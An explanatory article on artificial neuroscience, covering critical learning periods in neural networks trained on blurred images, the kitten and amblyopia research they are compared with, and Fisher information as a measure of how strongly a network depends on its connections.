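# Artificial neuroscience: biological effects as probes of how neural networks process information

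## What artificial neuroscience is and the biology it borrows

Artificial neuroscience is the study of artificial neural networks as experimental subjects, with known biological effects as the starting point for the experiments. An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers. Networks of this kind sort photographs, translate text and run chatbots. Their builders can read off every one of the numbers and still seldom explain how the numbers produce a given answer. Researchers in artificial neuroscience take an effect that biologists have documented in animals or people, set up comparable conditions for a network, and see whether the effect turns up and what makes it stronger or weaker. The biological effect acts as a probe of how the network works. (Machine-learning researchers also call a small trained classifier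 a "linear probe"; that is a different thing.)

The name comes from *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017), written by two computer scientists and a researcher in neurologic disease. They borrowed the critical period, an early stage of development in which a temporary deficit does lasting harm. A deficit is a corruption or removal of sensory input, such as the clouding of an infant's eye by a cataract. For the network, the deficit was a period of training on blurred images. Achille and colleagues listed "artificial neuroscience" among the paper's keywords for its 2019 presentation at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

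Achille and colleagues argued for the approach in only a few sentences of their conclusion. Neuroscientists have traditionally used mathematical models, which they understood well, to study brains, which they understood poorly. But information processing in modern networks is often as obscure as it is in a brain. Achille and colleagues therefore treated the biology as the better understood of the two and used "well-known biological phenomena as probes" of the networks. They did so partly because they wanted AI systems whose behaviour people can understand and predict. It is harder to establish that a shared effect explains a network than to show that the effect exists.

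Their main aim was not to investigate the brain through networks, and they did not argue that networks must be valid models of the brain because both have critical periods. This separates artificial neuroscience from brain modelling, which uses a network to stand in for a brain and is useful only to the extent that the two are alike. Some neuroscientists, for instance, use a network as a proxy for a living neuron and design images on the proxy that should excite the real cell. Chris Olah (2021), in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, pointed out that such an image may contain something that excites the artificial units but has no effect on the living neuron. This problem does not arise when the finding is about the network itself.

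Achille and colleagues drew one inference about biology. Critical periods are usually explained by biochemistry, which artificial networks don't have, so if a network shows one, critical periods can arise without biochemical controls. This argument shows what is possible, but not what causes critical periods in kittens. They also suggested testing whether brains prune connections because information has already settled into place, rather than information settling because connections are pruned, as the standard view holds.

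### How a network learns

The network in most of their experiments sorts small colour photographs, 32 pixels by 32, into ten classes. It is built from units, or artificial neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a *weight*, adds up the products and rescales the sum. It passes the result on if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise. The weights are the strengths of the connections. A *layer* is a set of units that process the same input in parallel, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. This network has nine layers with weights. Each unit in the first layer takes its input from a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colour channels, which requires 27 weights. The layer has 96 such sets of weights and applies each set at every position in the image. This reuse of weights makes the network *convolutional*. The last layer gives ten scores, which a final step turns into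 a probability for each class.

Training starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the network is: the lower the probability it gives to the correct class, the higher the loss. *Gradient descent* then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

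Here $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its slope with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ for the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the step. Each step uses a batch of 128 images. The training set holds 50,000 images, so one pass through it, called an *epoch*, takes about 391 steps. In comparisons with animals, the number of epochs takes the place of age.

In the main experiments, the learning rate starts at 0.05 and falls by 3% every epoch, reaching about 0.02 after 30 epochs and 0.0024 after 100. This schedule could explain any critical period in a network simply by making later corrections smaller, so experimenters have to rule out that explanation. Another setting, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. After training, the experimenters measure accuracy on test images that were not used in training.

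### The network as an experimental subject

Olah works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. He wrote his essay because he was surprised by how much easier his job is than a neuroscientist's, though he says he knows little about neuroscience. A neuroscientist records from a limited number of cells, with limited choice of which, while the animal sees a limited number of stimuli. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit's response to millions of images, without recording noise or fatigue, and can test the same unchanged units again. Neuroscientists have also put great effort into the connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which. An artificial network's weights also show how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits, which even a complete connectome would not.

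Convolution also reduces the number of distinct units to study. The human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons. By Olah's count, the early visual layers of InceptionV1, a well-studied image classifier, contain about 1,000 distinct units, few enough to examine one by one.

Neuroscientists can switch living neurons on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics. In an artificial network, an experimenter can silence a unit by setting its output to zero, which is called a *lesion* or *ablation*, or change a single weight. Among Olah's examples, Bau and colleagues removed trees and windows from a network's generated pictures by silencing units, and Hilton and colleagues blinded a game-playing agent to one kind of enemy while its other skills stayed intact. Experimenters can also start from random noise and adjust an image until one unit responds strongly. Whatever appears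 in the image is there because it raised the response, so the method helps distinguish a unit that detects dog heads from one that detects ears and responds to dog heads only because they have ears. Researchers can also all study the same network, whereas laboratory animals die and their neurons change. Olah and his collaborators, for example, all know one particular unit of InceptionV1 as the car detector.

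Olah's list concerns networks that have already been trained. Critical-period research also benefits from control over training, because an experimenter can train a network from scratch dozens of times and change only the epoch at which a deficit begins. In kittens, measuring how a deficit's effect depends on when it begins requires a separate group of animals for each starting age.

Access of this kind does not by itself provide understanding, and researchers disagree about what would. Some judge interpretability methods by benchmarks, others by user studies. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed a third standard, which is to study a network as natural scientists study an organism and make claims about it that an experiment could refute. They made three such claims: that networks contain features, meaning directions in the space of unit activity that stand for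 something recognisable; that weights join features into circuits; and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They kept the claims small so that they could be tested. Someone who understands a circuit, for instance, should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

They conceded that statements about a circuit cover very little of what a network does. It is hard to find statements about a whole network that are reliably true, and hard even to say which ones would be interesting. A biological effect helps because it provides a statement about a whole system, such as that a deficit lowers final performance if it occurs early but not if it occurs later. An experiment can refute that statement for a given network. However, the effect does not explain which circuits are responsible or how they produce it.

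### Kittens with one eye closed

The best-studied critical period is that of the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Each neuron there responds to one patch of the visual field. In a normal cat, most respond to both eyes, but often more to one, a preference called ocular dominance. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sorted the cells by this preference into seven groups, which *Neural circuits for binocular vision* describes. Cells in group 1 respond only to the eye on the opposite side of the head, those in group 4 about equally to both eyes, and those in group 7 only to the eye on the same side.

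In the early 1960s, Hubel and Wiesel closed one eye of newborn kittens, without a clear hypothesis about what they would find. After at least a month, over 98% of the neurons they recorded did not respond to the eye that had been shut, according to *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) recounts that the kittens were clumsy when they had to rely on the reopened eye, and that the same procedure shifted ocular dominance far less in an adult cat.

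Accounts of the timing agree more on the overall pattern than on the dates. *Treatment of amblyopia in the adult* reports that Hubel and Wiesel saw susceptibility begin suddenly near the start of the fourth week, stay strong between the sixth and eighth weeks, and disappear after the third month. *Fast Recovery of the Amblyopic Eye Acuity of Kittens* describes a more gradual change, in which susceptibility rises from low values at about a week of age, peaks at four to five weeks, and declines to almost nothing between four and eight months. For their comparison with networks, Achille and colleagues used an experiment in which Olson and Freeman closed one eye for only 10 to 12 days, starting at different ages. In this literature, *sensitivity* means the harm done by a deficit of fixed length, plotted against the time it starts.

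Hubel and Wiesel concluded that the two eyes compete for the cortex, and that a closed eye loses mainly because the other is open. When they closed both eyes from birth, more than half of the cells still responded to both. When they covered the eyes alternately, so that the two never worked together, nearly every cell ended up responding to only one eye.

Mower found that rearing cats in complete darkness lengthens their critical period, and Achille and colleagues read the evidence as showing that the resulting harm is milder than in animals reared in the light. *A Critical Look at Critical Periods* (Gorzek and Trachtenberg, 2025) describes a sharper contrast in ferrets. Neurons in V1 normally become selective for the orientation of edges. In ferrets raised in the dark, this selectivity develops but stops short of the adult level. In ferrets with both eyelids sutured, which lets in some poor-quality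 light, it fails to mature. Bad input can evidently do more damage than none, so experimenters can look for this effect in a network, as well as for the timing.

The human counterpart is amblyopia, or "lazy eye", a loss of vision that persists after doctors correct the fault in the eye, because the fault has already disturbed the development of the visual pathway. It affects about 2.2 million children in the United States (Duffy, Bear and colleagues, 2023, *Human deprivation amblyopia*). Most cases come from misaligned eyes or unequal focus. Obstruction by a cataract causes only 3–4%, but these cases are the most severe and need treatment much earlier. Doctors can treat most amblyopia up to about age seven, but infants born with a cataract in one eye do poorly if treatment starts after four months, with acuity from about 20/160 down to seeing only a moving hand. Specialists recommend surgery,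 a corrective lens and patching of the good eye before six weeks of age.

Most animal experiments close one eyelid, because that is easy and the effects are large and consistent. As a result, the rarest human form has the most animal data. The match between network and animal is loose even for cataracts, because Achille and colleagues imitated a cataract in their network but compared the results with kittens that had one eye shut. The data on cataracts in animals were too thin for a proper sensitivity curve.

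### What opens and closes the window

Plasticity is the readiness of a brain, or a network, to change in response to new input. On the standard account, a critical period opens when inhibition from parvalbumin cells matures. These are fast-firing neurons that inhibit other cells through the chemical messenger GABA. *Regulation of the E/I-balance by the neural matrisome* cites evidence from mice with a disrupted gene for an enzyme that makes GABA. Closing one eye does not shift ocular dominance in these mice, but benzodiazepines, drugs that strengthen the effect of GABA, give them this plasticity. In normal young mice, strengthening inhibition makes the critical period start early. Researchers have also transplanted immature parvalbumin cells into adult mice. A new critical period followed about 34 days later, when the cells had reached the age at which a mouse's own parvalbumin cells are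 thought to open the first one.

*Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* lists several molecular "brakes" that biologists think close the critical period. Perineuronal nets are meshes of protein and sugar that form around neurons towards the end of the period. The Nogo receptor passes on growth-blocking signals from myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. PirB is another receptor that acts as a brake, and the protein Lynx1 affects the balance of excitation and inhibition. When these brakes are lifted in adult rodents, for example by dissolving the nets with an enzyme, closing one eye can shift ocular dominance again.

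Gorzek and Trachtenberg accept that the critical period closes, but deny that it opens after an earlier period without plasticity. They point out that at eye opening, the eye on the opposite side of the head drives nearly all of V1, and for about a week its responses strengthen with or without vision. Responses to the same-side eye appear later and need good vision through both eyes. If an experimenter closes the opposite-side eye during that first week, its responses still develop almost normally, while those of the open, same-side eye fail to strengthen as they should. The balance between the eyes therefore does not shift towards the open one, and the experimenter records no effect even though the closure has done harm. On this view, earlier researchers concluded that there was no plasticity because their measure could not detect this harm.

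Gorzek and Trachtenberg's deeper objection to the measure is that ocular dominance has no known function. A cell that one eye dominates almost completely can still have normal tuning for depth. They also reinterpret the role of inhibition, arguing that it consolidates changes that vision has made and that a brief drop in inhibition lets the cortex change after an eye closes. Recordings in mice show that excitation and inhibition are already balanced at eye opening, and animals with artificially early inhibition fail to develop some normal binocular neurons.

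The kitten curve that Achille and colleagues compared with networks is based on counts of V1 cells that had lost their connection to one eye, which is the kind of measure in dispute. If Gorzek and Trachtenberg are right, the low sensitivity at the start of that curve may partly reflect how the experimenters scored the cells. The later decline is better supported, because both sides accept it and children with untreated cataracts show its consequences.

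Makin and Krakauer also dispute the textbook idea that the open eye "takes over" territory from the closed one. They argue that an existing input grew stronger, which is a simpler explanation because most V1 cells respond to both eyes to begin with. They also argue that maps of ocular dominance show sharp borders because the maps give every cell one of two colours.

### Reopening the window in adults

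Amblyopia is not always permanent. Adults with the condition sometimes regain sight in the weak eye after injury or disease has destroyed the good one. One explanation is that the good eye had been suppressing signals from the weak eye. Another is that silence from the good eye allows the weak connections to grow. Fong, Duffy and colleagues (2021) tested these explanations against each other in *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period*. If suppression fully explains the recovery, it should last only while the good eye is silent, but if the weak connections grow, it should outlast the silence.

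Researchers closed one eye of young mice for three weeks, until well past the critical period, and then silenced the other with a single injection of tetrodotoxin, a nerve poison that wears off within days. Before the injection, the cortex's response to the deprived eye was about half that of normal littermates. Afterwards it rose to a level comparable to theirs and stayed there for weeks, and the injected eye recovered too. Mice injected with salt water did not improve. Closing the good eye for a week, the equivalent of patching it, produced only a temporary gain. Cats also made lasting recoveries at ages when conventional treatment fails, which matters because several treatments that worked in rodents had disappointed in cats. A November 2025 study in *Cell Reports*, described by MIT News, found that anaesthetising the retina of the *weak* eye instead for a couple of days restored the brain's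 response to that eye in adult mice.

These results suggest that the end of a critical period suppresses the ability to change rather than eliminating it. Ordinary experience no longer repairs the damage, but an unusual intervention can. People have benefited much less so far. None of the drugs that Fong and colleagues reviewed, including the antidepressant fluoxetine, had shown meaningful clinical benefit in a human study by 2021. *Amblyopia in 2026* reports that adults can improve measurably by training on visual tasks or video games, though results vary considerably between training methods.

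## Blurred images early in training

The small photographs in the main experiments come from CIFAR-10, a standard public benchmark for image classifiers. To imitate a cataract, Achille and colleagues shrank each picture from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8, then enlarged it back to its original size by interpolation. The shrunken picture has 64 pixels instead of 1,024, so it keeps broad patches of light and colour but loses fine detail. They report that an ordinary blur has a very similar effect, but shrinking makes it clearer how much information the network loses.

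### Two ways of timing the blur

In the first experiment, each network trained on blurred pictures for $t_0$ epochs and then on clear ones for another 160. A control network had no blur ($t_0 = 0$) and trained on clear pictures for the same 160 epochs. A lower final score could therefore not come from less training on clear pictures.

Networks recovered if the training images were blurred only briefly. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, final performance fell severely, with up to three times the control's error. An undisturbed network improves fastest during roughly these epochs. Achille and colleagues describe the loss as permanent, regardless of further training. However, they continued training for 160 epochs at an ever smaller learning rate, which doesn't show whether a network would recover if the learning rate were raised again.

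In this design a longer blur also ends later, so the results can't separate the length of the deficit from its timing. The second experiment fixed the length at 40 epochs and varied the starting point. Achille and colleagues define the sensitivity at epoch $t$ as the resulting rise in final test error:

$$S_k(t) = E(\text{blur from } t \text{ to } t+k) - E(\text{no blur})$$

Here $E$ is the test error at the end of training and $k$ is the length of the blur, in this case 40 epochs. Sensitivity peaked for blurs that began around epoch 30. Blurs that began after the network's progress had levelled off did little or no harm.

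Blur does the most damage some time after training begins. A blur over epochs 0 to 40 did less damage than one over epochs 30 to 70, even though the second network had already trained on clear pictures for 30 epochs. The learning rate may account for part of this difference. On the standard schedule it drops to about 0.015 by epoch 40 and about 0.006 by epoch 70, so the network with the later blur had to recover in smaller steps.

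### Which deficits do harm

Networks can recover from drastic changes in their training data, which suggests that the critical period for blur isn't simply a result of the data changing partway through. In one experiment, Achille and colleagues turned every picture upside down for the first part of training. In another, they shuffled the class labels, so that pictures of one class carried the name of another. In both cases, the network quickly returned to its normal accuracy once the data were corrected, however late the correction came.

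The difference seems to depend on which parts of the network have to change. An upside-down photograph contains the same kinds of edges and textures as an upright one, so the early layers can go on detecting them. Shuffled labels affect only the last layer, which matches features to names. Blur removes the fine detail that the early layers would otherwise learn to detect. Achille and colleagues compare the flipped pictures to experiments in which adults adapted quickly to goggles that inverted their vision. They conclude that a critical period arises for deficits in the low-level statistics of the input, but not for changes that preserve those statistics.

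More surprisingly, Achille and colleagues found that replacing every picture with white noise, random values with no image in them, did much less lasting harm than blurring the pictures. A blurred photograph still contains its overall layout and colours, whereas noise contains no information about the photographs, so noise should have done more harm if missing information were the cause. Their explanation is that blurred pictures are informative enough to learn from but wrong in one consistent way, so the network incorrectly learns that images have no fine structure, which it does not learn from noise.

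The first layer of the network offers some direct support. Each of its filters, the sets of 27 weights described earlier, can be displayed as a tiny picture of the pattern that excites it. In a network trained without a deficit, many filters change abruptly from one pixel to the next, so they respond to fine detail. In a network trained only on blurred pictures, all the filters are smooth. They also stayed smooth when training switched to clear pictures after the critical period. This evidence comes from looking at the filters, without a numerical measure, but it shows that the network failed to acquire filters that respond to fine detail.

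Achille and colleagues trained a network on noise to simulate rearing an animal in darkness. The network had to memorise the label of each pattern in a fixed set of noise patterns. They used noise instead of blank images because a network that receives the same blank input every time soon finds a trivial solution and can then no longer learn from new data. They also argue that the light-sensitive cells of the eye produce some random activity even in the dark.

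For the animal comparison, they cite Mower's work on dark-reared cats. Mitchell and Maurer (2022) describe a closer parallel in *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited*, a review of the animal and human evidence. Kittens that spend their first four months in darkness can eventually reach normal acuity (the ability to make out fine detail). Kittens with both eyes sutured shut recover less, which agrees with the results in ferrets.

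The causes may still differ. Darkness seems to postpone the kitten's development. It slows the whole time course of the critical period, both the rise in vulnerability and the decline, while suturing both eyelids leaves the timing unchanged. Mitchell and Maurer infer that darkness acts by removing all visually driven activity, which probably alters the molecules that regulate plasticity. Training on noise doesn't delay a network in this way. Gradient descent keeps changing the weights at every step as the network memorises random patterns, which is a demanding but irrelevant task.

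### Ruling out other explanations

The falling learning rate is the most obvious alternative explanation, because a network whose blur ends at epoch 60 starts training on clear pictures at a rate of about 0.008, while the control network started at 0.05. Achille and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the learning rate fixed at 0.001. The critical period lasted longer but followed a similar course, so it can occur without a falling learning rate.

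This control can't rule out that larger steps would repair the damage. The standard schedule takes about 128 epochs to lower the learning rate to 0.001, so the network with the fixed rate took small steps throughout. The experiment shows only that the effect doesn't depend on a change in step size. The networks trained first on flipped pictures provide a second check, because they recovered even though their learning rate had also fallen by the time the pictures turned upright.

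In another control, Achille and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each unit in such a network receives input from every unit in the layer below, without the small repeated patches of a convolutional network. Blur still produced a critical period, so the effect doesn't require convolution, natural photographs, learning-rate changes or weight decay, all of which were absent from this experiment.

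Vanishing gradients do not seem to explain the critical period. Training works out corrections at the output and passes them back layer by layer, and when gradients vanish, these corrections become so weak on the way that the first layers hardly change. If blur made this worse, the early layers might never receive the corrections they need to learn fine detail. ResNet-18 has shortcut connections around its layers that help corrections reach the early ones, yet its critical period was, if anything, sharper than that of the standard network. Achille and colleagues also measured the size of the corrections during training and found that blur did not shrink them and even seemed to increase them.

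The blur did more harm the more convolutional layers a network had. This comparison used a fixed learning rate to keep the rate from affecting the result. But each added block of layers also doubled the number of filters and halved the resolution of the feature maps, so the deeper networks were wider too. The result shows that blur harms larger networks of this design more, and depth is one plausible reason.

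The last two controls concern the training method. Weight decay, the slight pull of every weight towards zero, did not cause the critical period, which was still present without it but shorter and sharper. Stronger weight decay made the period longer and less sharp, up to the point where the network no longer trained properly. Achille and colleagues suggest that weight decay slows learning and stops the higher layers from changing enough to compensate for the blur, which leaves more of the adjustment to the lower layers. They also replaced ordinary gradient descent with Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent size and variability of its gradient. The critical period was similar, so it does not depend on the rule for taking steps.

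Together, these experiments make it unlikely that the critical period is specific to one architecture or training recipe. However, they all use small image classifiers and the same kind of blur, and most vary one factor at a time.

### How close the match with kittens is

Achille and colleagues plotted animal data beside both of their network curves. They paired the first curve with the visual acuity of kittens that had one eye closed from birth, plotted against the age at which the eye was opened. They paired the second with Olson and Freeman's data on short closures at different ages. The curves in each pair look alike. The longer the early deficit, the worse the outcome, and a short deficit does the most harm if it starts somewhat after the beginning of training or life.

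The horizontal axis is in epochs for the network and days for the kitten, and there is no independent way to convert one to the other. The vertical axes also measure different things. The network's score is its accuracy at naming objects. Researchers measure a kitten's acuity by whether it can tell a striped panel from a plain grey one, a test that Achille and colleagues thought might be trivial for a convolutional network. Olson and Freeman counted cells in the visual cortex. The plots also show normal development as a dashed line, whose height the researchers rescaled to fit. Because the curves can be stretched so freely, the comparison can test little more than whether sensitivity rises and then falls.

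The animal curve is also less certain than it looks in print. According to Mitchell and Maurer, Olson and Freeman studied 14 deprived kittens under 11 different conditions, which is little more than one animal per condition, and compared them with four normal ones. The smooth line through such data comes from a formula with four adjustable numbers:

$$f(t) = e^{-(t-d)/\tau_1} - k\,e^{-(t-d)/\tau_2}$$

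In this formula, $t$ is age, $d$ shifts the curve along the age axis, the two $\tau$ values set how fast the curve's two parts fade, and $k$ sets the weight of the second part. A formula of this kind easily produces a rise and a fall. Mitchell and Maurer say that existing studies cover the first two months of a cat's life well, but the later decline much less well.

The networks and kittens also differed in recovery time. The networks had 160 epochs of clear pictures before their final test, while Achille and colleagues describe the kittens in the acuity curve as tested when the eye opened. If that description is accurate, the curve includes harm that later vision would have undone. Mitchell and Maurer report that kittens seem unable to see shapes with a newly opened eye but then improve over weeks, with substantial recovery even after four months of closure.

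The most important difference is the competition between the eyes, which causes much of the harm when only one is closed. The blurred network has a single stream of images, so nothing competes with the degraded input. Children born with cataracts in both eyes would be a closer match, but the evidence on them complicates the comparison further. Children with a cataract in one eye tend to do worse on simple measures such as acuity than children with cataracts in both. The reverse is true for more complex abilities, such as Mitchell and Maurer's example of judging the overall direction of a field of moving dots. Children treated for a cataract in one eye needed a signal about 1.5 times as strong as normal, and those treated for cataracts in both eyes needed one 4.9 times as strong. The network's task, naming objects, is closer to the complex abilities, whereas the kitten data concern acuity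 and individual cells.

Achille and colleagues also see a similarity in timing, because the critical period in their networks coincides with the phase of rapid early learning. Mitchell and Maurer's review contradicts this as a general rule for animals and people, since vulnerability can last long after normal development or end well before it. A child's acuity reaches the adult level at six or seven years, but a cataract can still damage it up to about ten. Sensitivity to overall motion keeps improving until about twelve, but only deprivation that begins in roughly the first year harms it. In cats, some cells in the visual cortex combine signals from the two eyes as they do in adults by three or four weeks of age, but closing an eye can disrupt this until at least ten months. Vision has several critical periods, one for each ability or group of cells, and the Olson and Freeman curve describes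 one of them.

For these reasons, the contrasts between deficits are better evidence than the curves. Many processes could produce a hump-shaped curve, but it is much harder to predict that upside-down pictures would do no lasting harm, or that noise would do less harm than blur.

### When early blur helps

Every healthy infant is born with blurred vision. A newborn's acuity is worse than 20/600, which means it must be within 20 feet to see what an adult with normal sight can see from 600. If early blur affected infants as it affected the network, nobody would see well. In *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018) proposed that the blurred phase is useful, and they also used a neural network to support the idea.

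Vogelsang and colleagues began with children who had surgery for cataracts they were born with. These children often have lasting trouble with faces, particularly with judging how the features fit together. The usual explanation is that they missed a critical period for learning about faces. The researchers suggested instead that the children's acuity is too high when they first begin to see. Newborns see only coarse shapes, so they have to combine information over large areas of the image. A child who first sees after surgery has much higher acuity than a newborn and can rely on small details.

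Researchers trained a version of AlexNet, an older image classifier, to recognise faces under different schedules. One schedule, meant to resemble normal infancy, had 250 epochs of strongly blurred faces followed by 250 epochs of clear ones. Others used only clear faces, only blurred faces, or clear faces before blurred ones. The network that began with blur developed larger receptive fields, the areas of the image that its units respond to, and it recognised faces better across a range of blur levels. According to the National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018), the receptive fields did not shrink again when the clear faces arrived, and even a fairly short period of blur enlarged them. Pawan Sinha, the senior researcher, warned against treating such networks too readily as stand-ins for human vision, though he considered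 their first layers a reasonable approximation.

Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated the experiment and obtained the same scores but interpreted them differently. Starting with blurred faces was the best of the original schedules only when they combined the results over all levels of blur in the test. The network trained only on clear faces did better on clear faces, but it did poorly on blurred ones because it had never trained on any. They also tested a schedule that the original study lacked, which mixed blurred and clear faces throughout training. This schedule beat blur-then-clear at every level of blur.

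They then trained two networks on the same 500 epochs of mixed faces, after first giving one of them an extra 250 epochs of blurred images. The network with the extra training did worse. They also tested with shrunken faces instead of blurred ones, reasoning that a distant face looks small to an adult, not blurred. Starting with blur gave no advantage there either. To test whether large receptive fields help with whole scenes, they used each network's learned features to recognise new faces, indoor scenes and flowers. The features from the network trained only on clear images worked better. The two groups exchanged letters in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2019, and Vogelsang and colleagues maintained in their reply that an early period of degraded vision may be adaptive.

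Later work narrowed the claim. Jang and Tong (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence*, gradually reduced the blur during training and found that networks trained on faces kept their ability to recognize blurred images, while networks trained on objects lost it. Avberšek and colleagues trained networks on objects in a similar order. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, point out that the benefit in that study lasted only if some blurred images stayed in the training set.

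The most direct link to critical periods comes from Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha (2025), in *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development*. They trained AlexNet to sort photographs of objects into 1,000 classes, using 50 epochs of blurred images and 50 of clear ones in various orders. Blurred images followed by clear ones gave the best overall results across blurred and clear tests, though they acknowledge that a mixed schedule would probably have done better. They then lowered the learning rate halfway through training to roughly imitate the decline in plasticity with age, which improved performance on blurred images by up to 6 percentage points. Some of this modest gain probably reflects the general advantage of finishing training in small steps, since networks on other schedules also improved a little. With the lower rate, 57 of the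 96 first-layer filters stayed more closely tuned to coarse patterns than with a constant rate.

These findings are compatible because the studies did not all measure the same thing. Achille and colleagues tested their networks only on clear pictures, where Katzhendler and Weinshall also found that early blur does harm. Vogelsang and colleagues counted performance on blurred pictures. In both lines of work, early blur biases the first layer towards coarse patterns, and some of that bias survives later training on clear images. The bias hurts a network that needs fine detail but helps one that must recognise a blurred face. The success of mixed training fits Achille and colleagues' explanation of the damage. A network that trains on blurred and clear pictures together sees fine detail throughout, so its training does not push it to ignore that detail.

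The groups also mean very different things by "clear". *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) matches the blur in training images to human acuity at each age, which gives a way to compare these meanings. Across an object that spans 15 degrees of the visual field, a person with 20/600 vision, roughly that of a newborn, can make out about 15 cycles (pairs of light and dark stripes), and a person with normal sight about 450. A picture 32 pixels wide can hold at most 16 cycles, and one 8 pixels wide at most 4. If a CIFAR-10 picture filled the same 15 degrees, the network's clear images would be about as coarse as a newborn's vision, and its blurred ones several times coarser than anything in normal infancy.

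## Fisher information as a measure of connection strength

A fall in accuracy shows that early blur has harmed a network, but not which part of it. In animals, researchers can trace the harm from closing an eye to changed connections in the visual cortex. An artificial network keeps the same connections throughout training, and only their weights change. Achille and colleagues therefore used *Fisher information*, a quantity from statistics, to measure how strongly the network's output depends on its connections, which they call *effective connectivity*.

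### Disturbing the weights

Fisher information measures how much the output changes when the weights $w$ change slightly. For an image $x$, the output is a probability $p_w(y|x)$ for each class $y$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose an experimenter disturbs the weights $w$ by a small amount $dw$. With no disturbance the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its slope there is also zero. The first term that counts is therefore the quadratic one:

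$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_w\,\|\,p_{w+dw}\big)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,dw\cdot F\,dw$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the training images. Achille and colleagues leave out the factor of ½, which changes the scale of the measure but not the shape of any curve. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, with one row and one column for every weight. It is the second derivative of the divergence, but because probabilities always add up to one, first derivatives are enough to calculate it:

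$$F=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[\,g\,g^{T}\,\big],\qquad g=\nabla_w\log p_w(y|x)$$

The gradient $g$ lists how fast the log-probability of label $y$ changes as each weight increases, and $\mathbb{E}_y$ is the average over the labels, weighted by their probabilities. Each diagonal entry of $F$ measures how much the output depends on one weight alone, and the other entries describe pairs of weights. If a weight's diagonal entry is close to zero, altering or removing that weight has little effect on the output.

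The smallest possible example has one weight $w$, an input of 1 and two classes, "yes" and "no". The probability of "yes" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. The gradient is $1-p$ if the label is "yes" and $-p$ if it is "no", so the average squared gradient is

$$F = p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

At $w=0$ the network gives each class a probability of 0.5, and $F$ is 0.25. Raising the weight to 0.1 raises the probability of "yes" to 0.525. The approximation gives a divergence of ½ × 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.00125, which matches the exact value to three significant digits.

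To calculate the Fisher information, the experimenter draws a label for each image at random from the network's own probabilities and computes the gradient as if that label were correct. With true labels, the gradients would instead reflect how strongly training is still correcting the network. Achille and colleagues also tracked those ordinary training gradients and found that they showed no clear trend and did not match sensitivity to blur.

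The full matrix is far too large to compute. The nine-layer network in the main experiments has about 1.6 million weights, so $F$ would have about 2.6 trillion entries. Achille and colleagues computed only its *trace*, the sum of the diagonal entries, which is simply the average squared length of the gradient:

$$\mathrm{tr}(F)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[\,\|g\|^2\,\big]$$

The trace ignores how weights act together, so they also approximated the log-determinant of the matrix, which includes those joint effects, and it followed the same trend. The trace is also noisy if the loss changes irregularly from one set of weights to the next, so they mostly measured it in ResNets, where the loss is smoother. For other networks they estimated how much random noise each weight could tolerate before the loss rose, since weights with higher Fisher information tolerate less noise.

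### The trace rises and then falls

The trace rose sharply at first, then began to fall at about the time test accuracy levelled off. Accuracy continued to improve slightly during the fall, so the network was still learning while depending less on its connections. Achille and colleagues call the rise a "memorization" phase and the fall a "forgetting" or "reorganization" phase, in which they think the network sheds redundant connections and discards irrelevant detail.

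The curve also followed the network's sensitivity to blur, for blurs of both 40 and 60 epochs. This is surprising, because the two quantities come from different networks and different stages of training. The trace describes an undisturbed network at a single moment, whereas sensitivity depends on the final test error of blurred networks. To compare them, Achille and colleagues fitted the formula

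$$F(t)=a\,e^{c\,S_k(t)}+b$$

in which $F(t)$ is the trace at epoch $t$, $S_k(t)$ is the sensitivity, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are free to vary. These three numbers can stretch the sensitivity curve vertically but can't move its peak sideways, so the fit did not create the agreement in timing. The agreement does depend on how the researchers date each blur. They plot it at the epoch when it starts, and if they plotted a 40-epoch blur at its midpoint, the sensitivity peak would come 20 epochs later. The match is also a correlation between two humps, and anything else that peaks during rapid learning would match about as well.

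In networks first trained on blurred pictures, the trace grew larger than normal and stayed larger even after the pictures became clear. Achille and colleagues suggest that the blur removes the features that would let a network treat similar pictures alike, so it has to memorise the label for each picture. Memorising takes more information than learning a general rule.

### Information plasticity

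Comparing layers tells us more about the damage. In a normally trained network, the middle layers (the third to the fifth) had the largest share of the Fisher information, but after 100 epochs of blur, the top layers did. This makes sense because blur destroys the small and medium-sized details that the middle layers would process.

If the blur ended early, the top layers quickly lost information and the middle layers gained some. If it ended late, each layer's share stayed almost constant, and the middle layers remained underdeveloped. Achille and colleagues call this ability to redistribute information among the layers *information plasticity* and say a network has lost it once its critical period is over. Turning the pictures upside down, which does no lasting harm, did not change the layers' shares. Noise shifted information towards the lower layers, which may be why networks recover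 from noise more easily than from blur.

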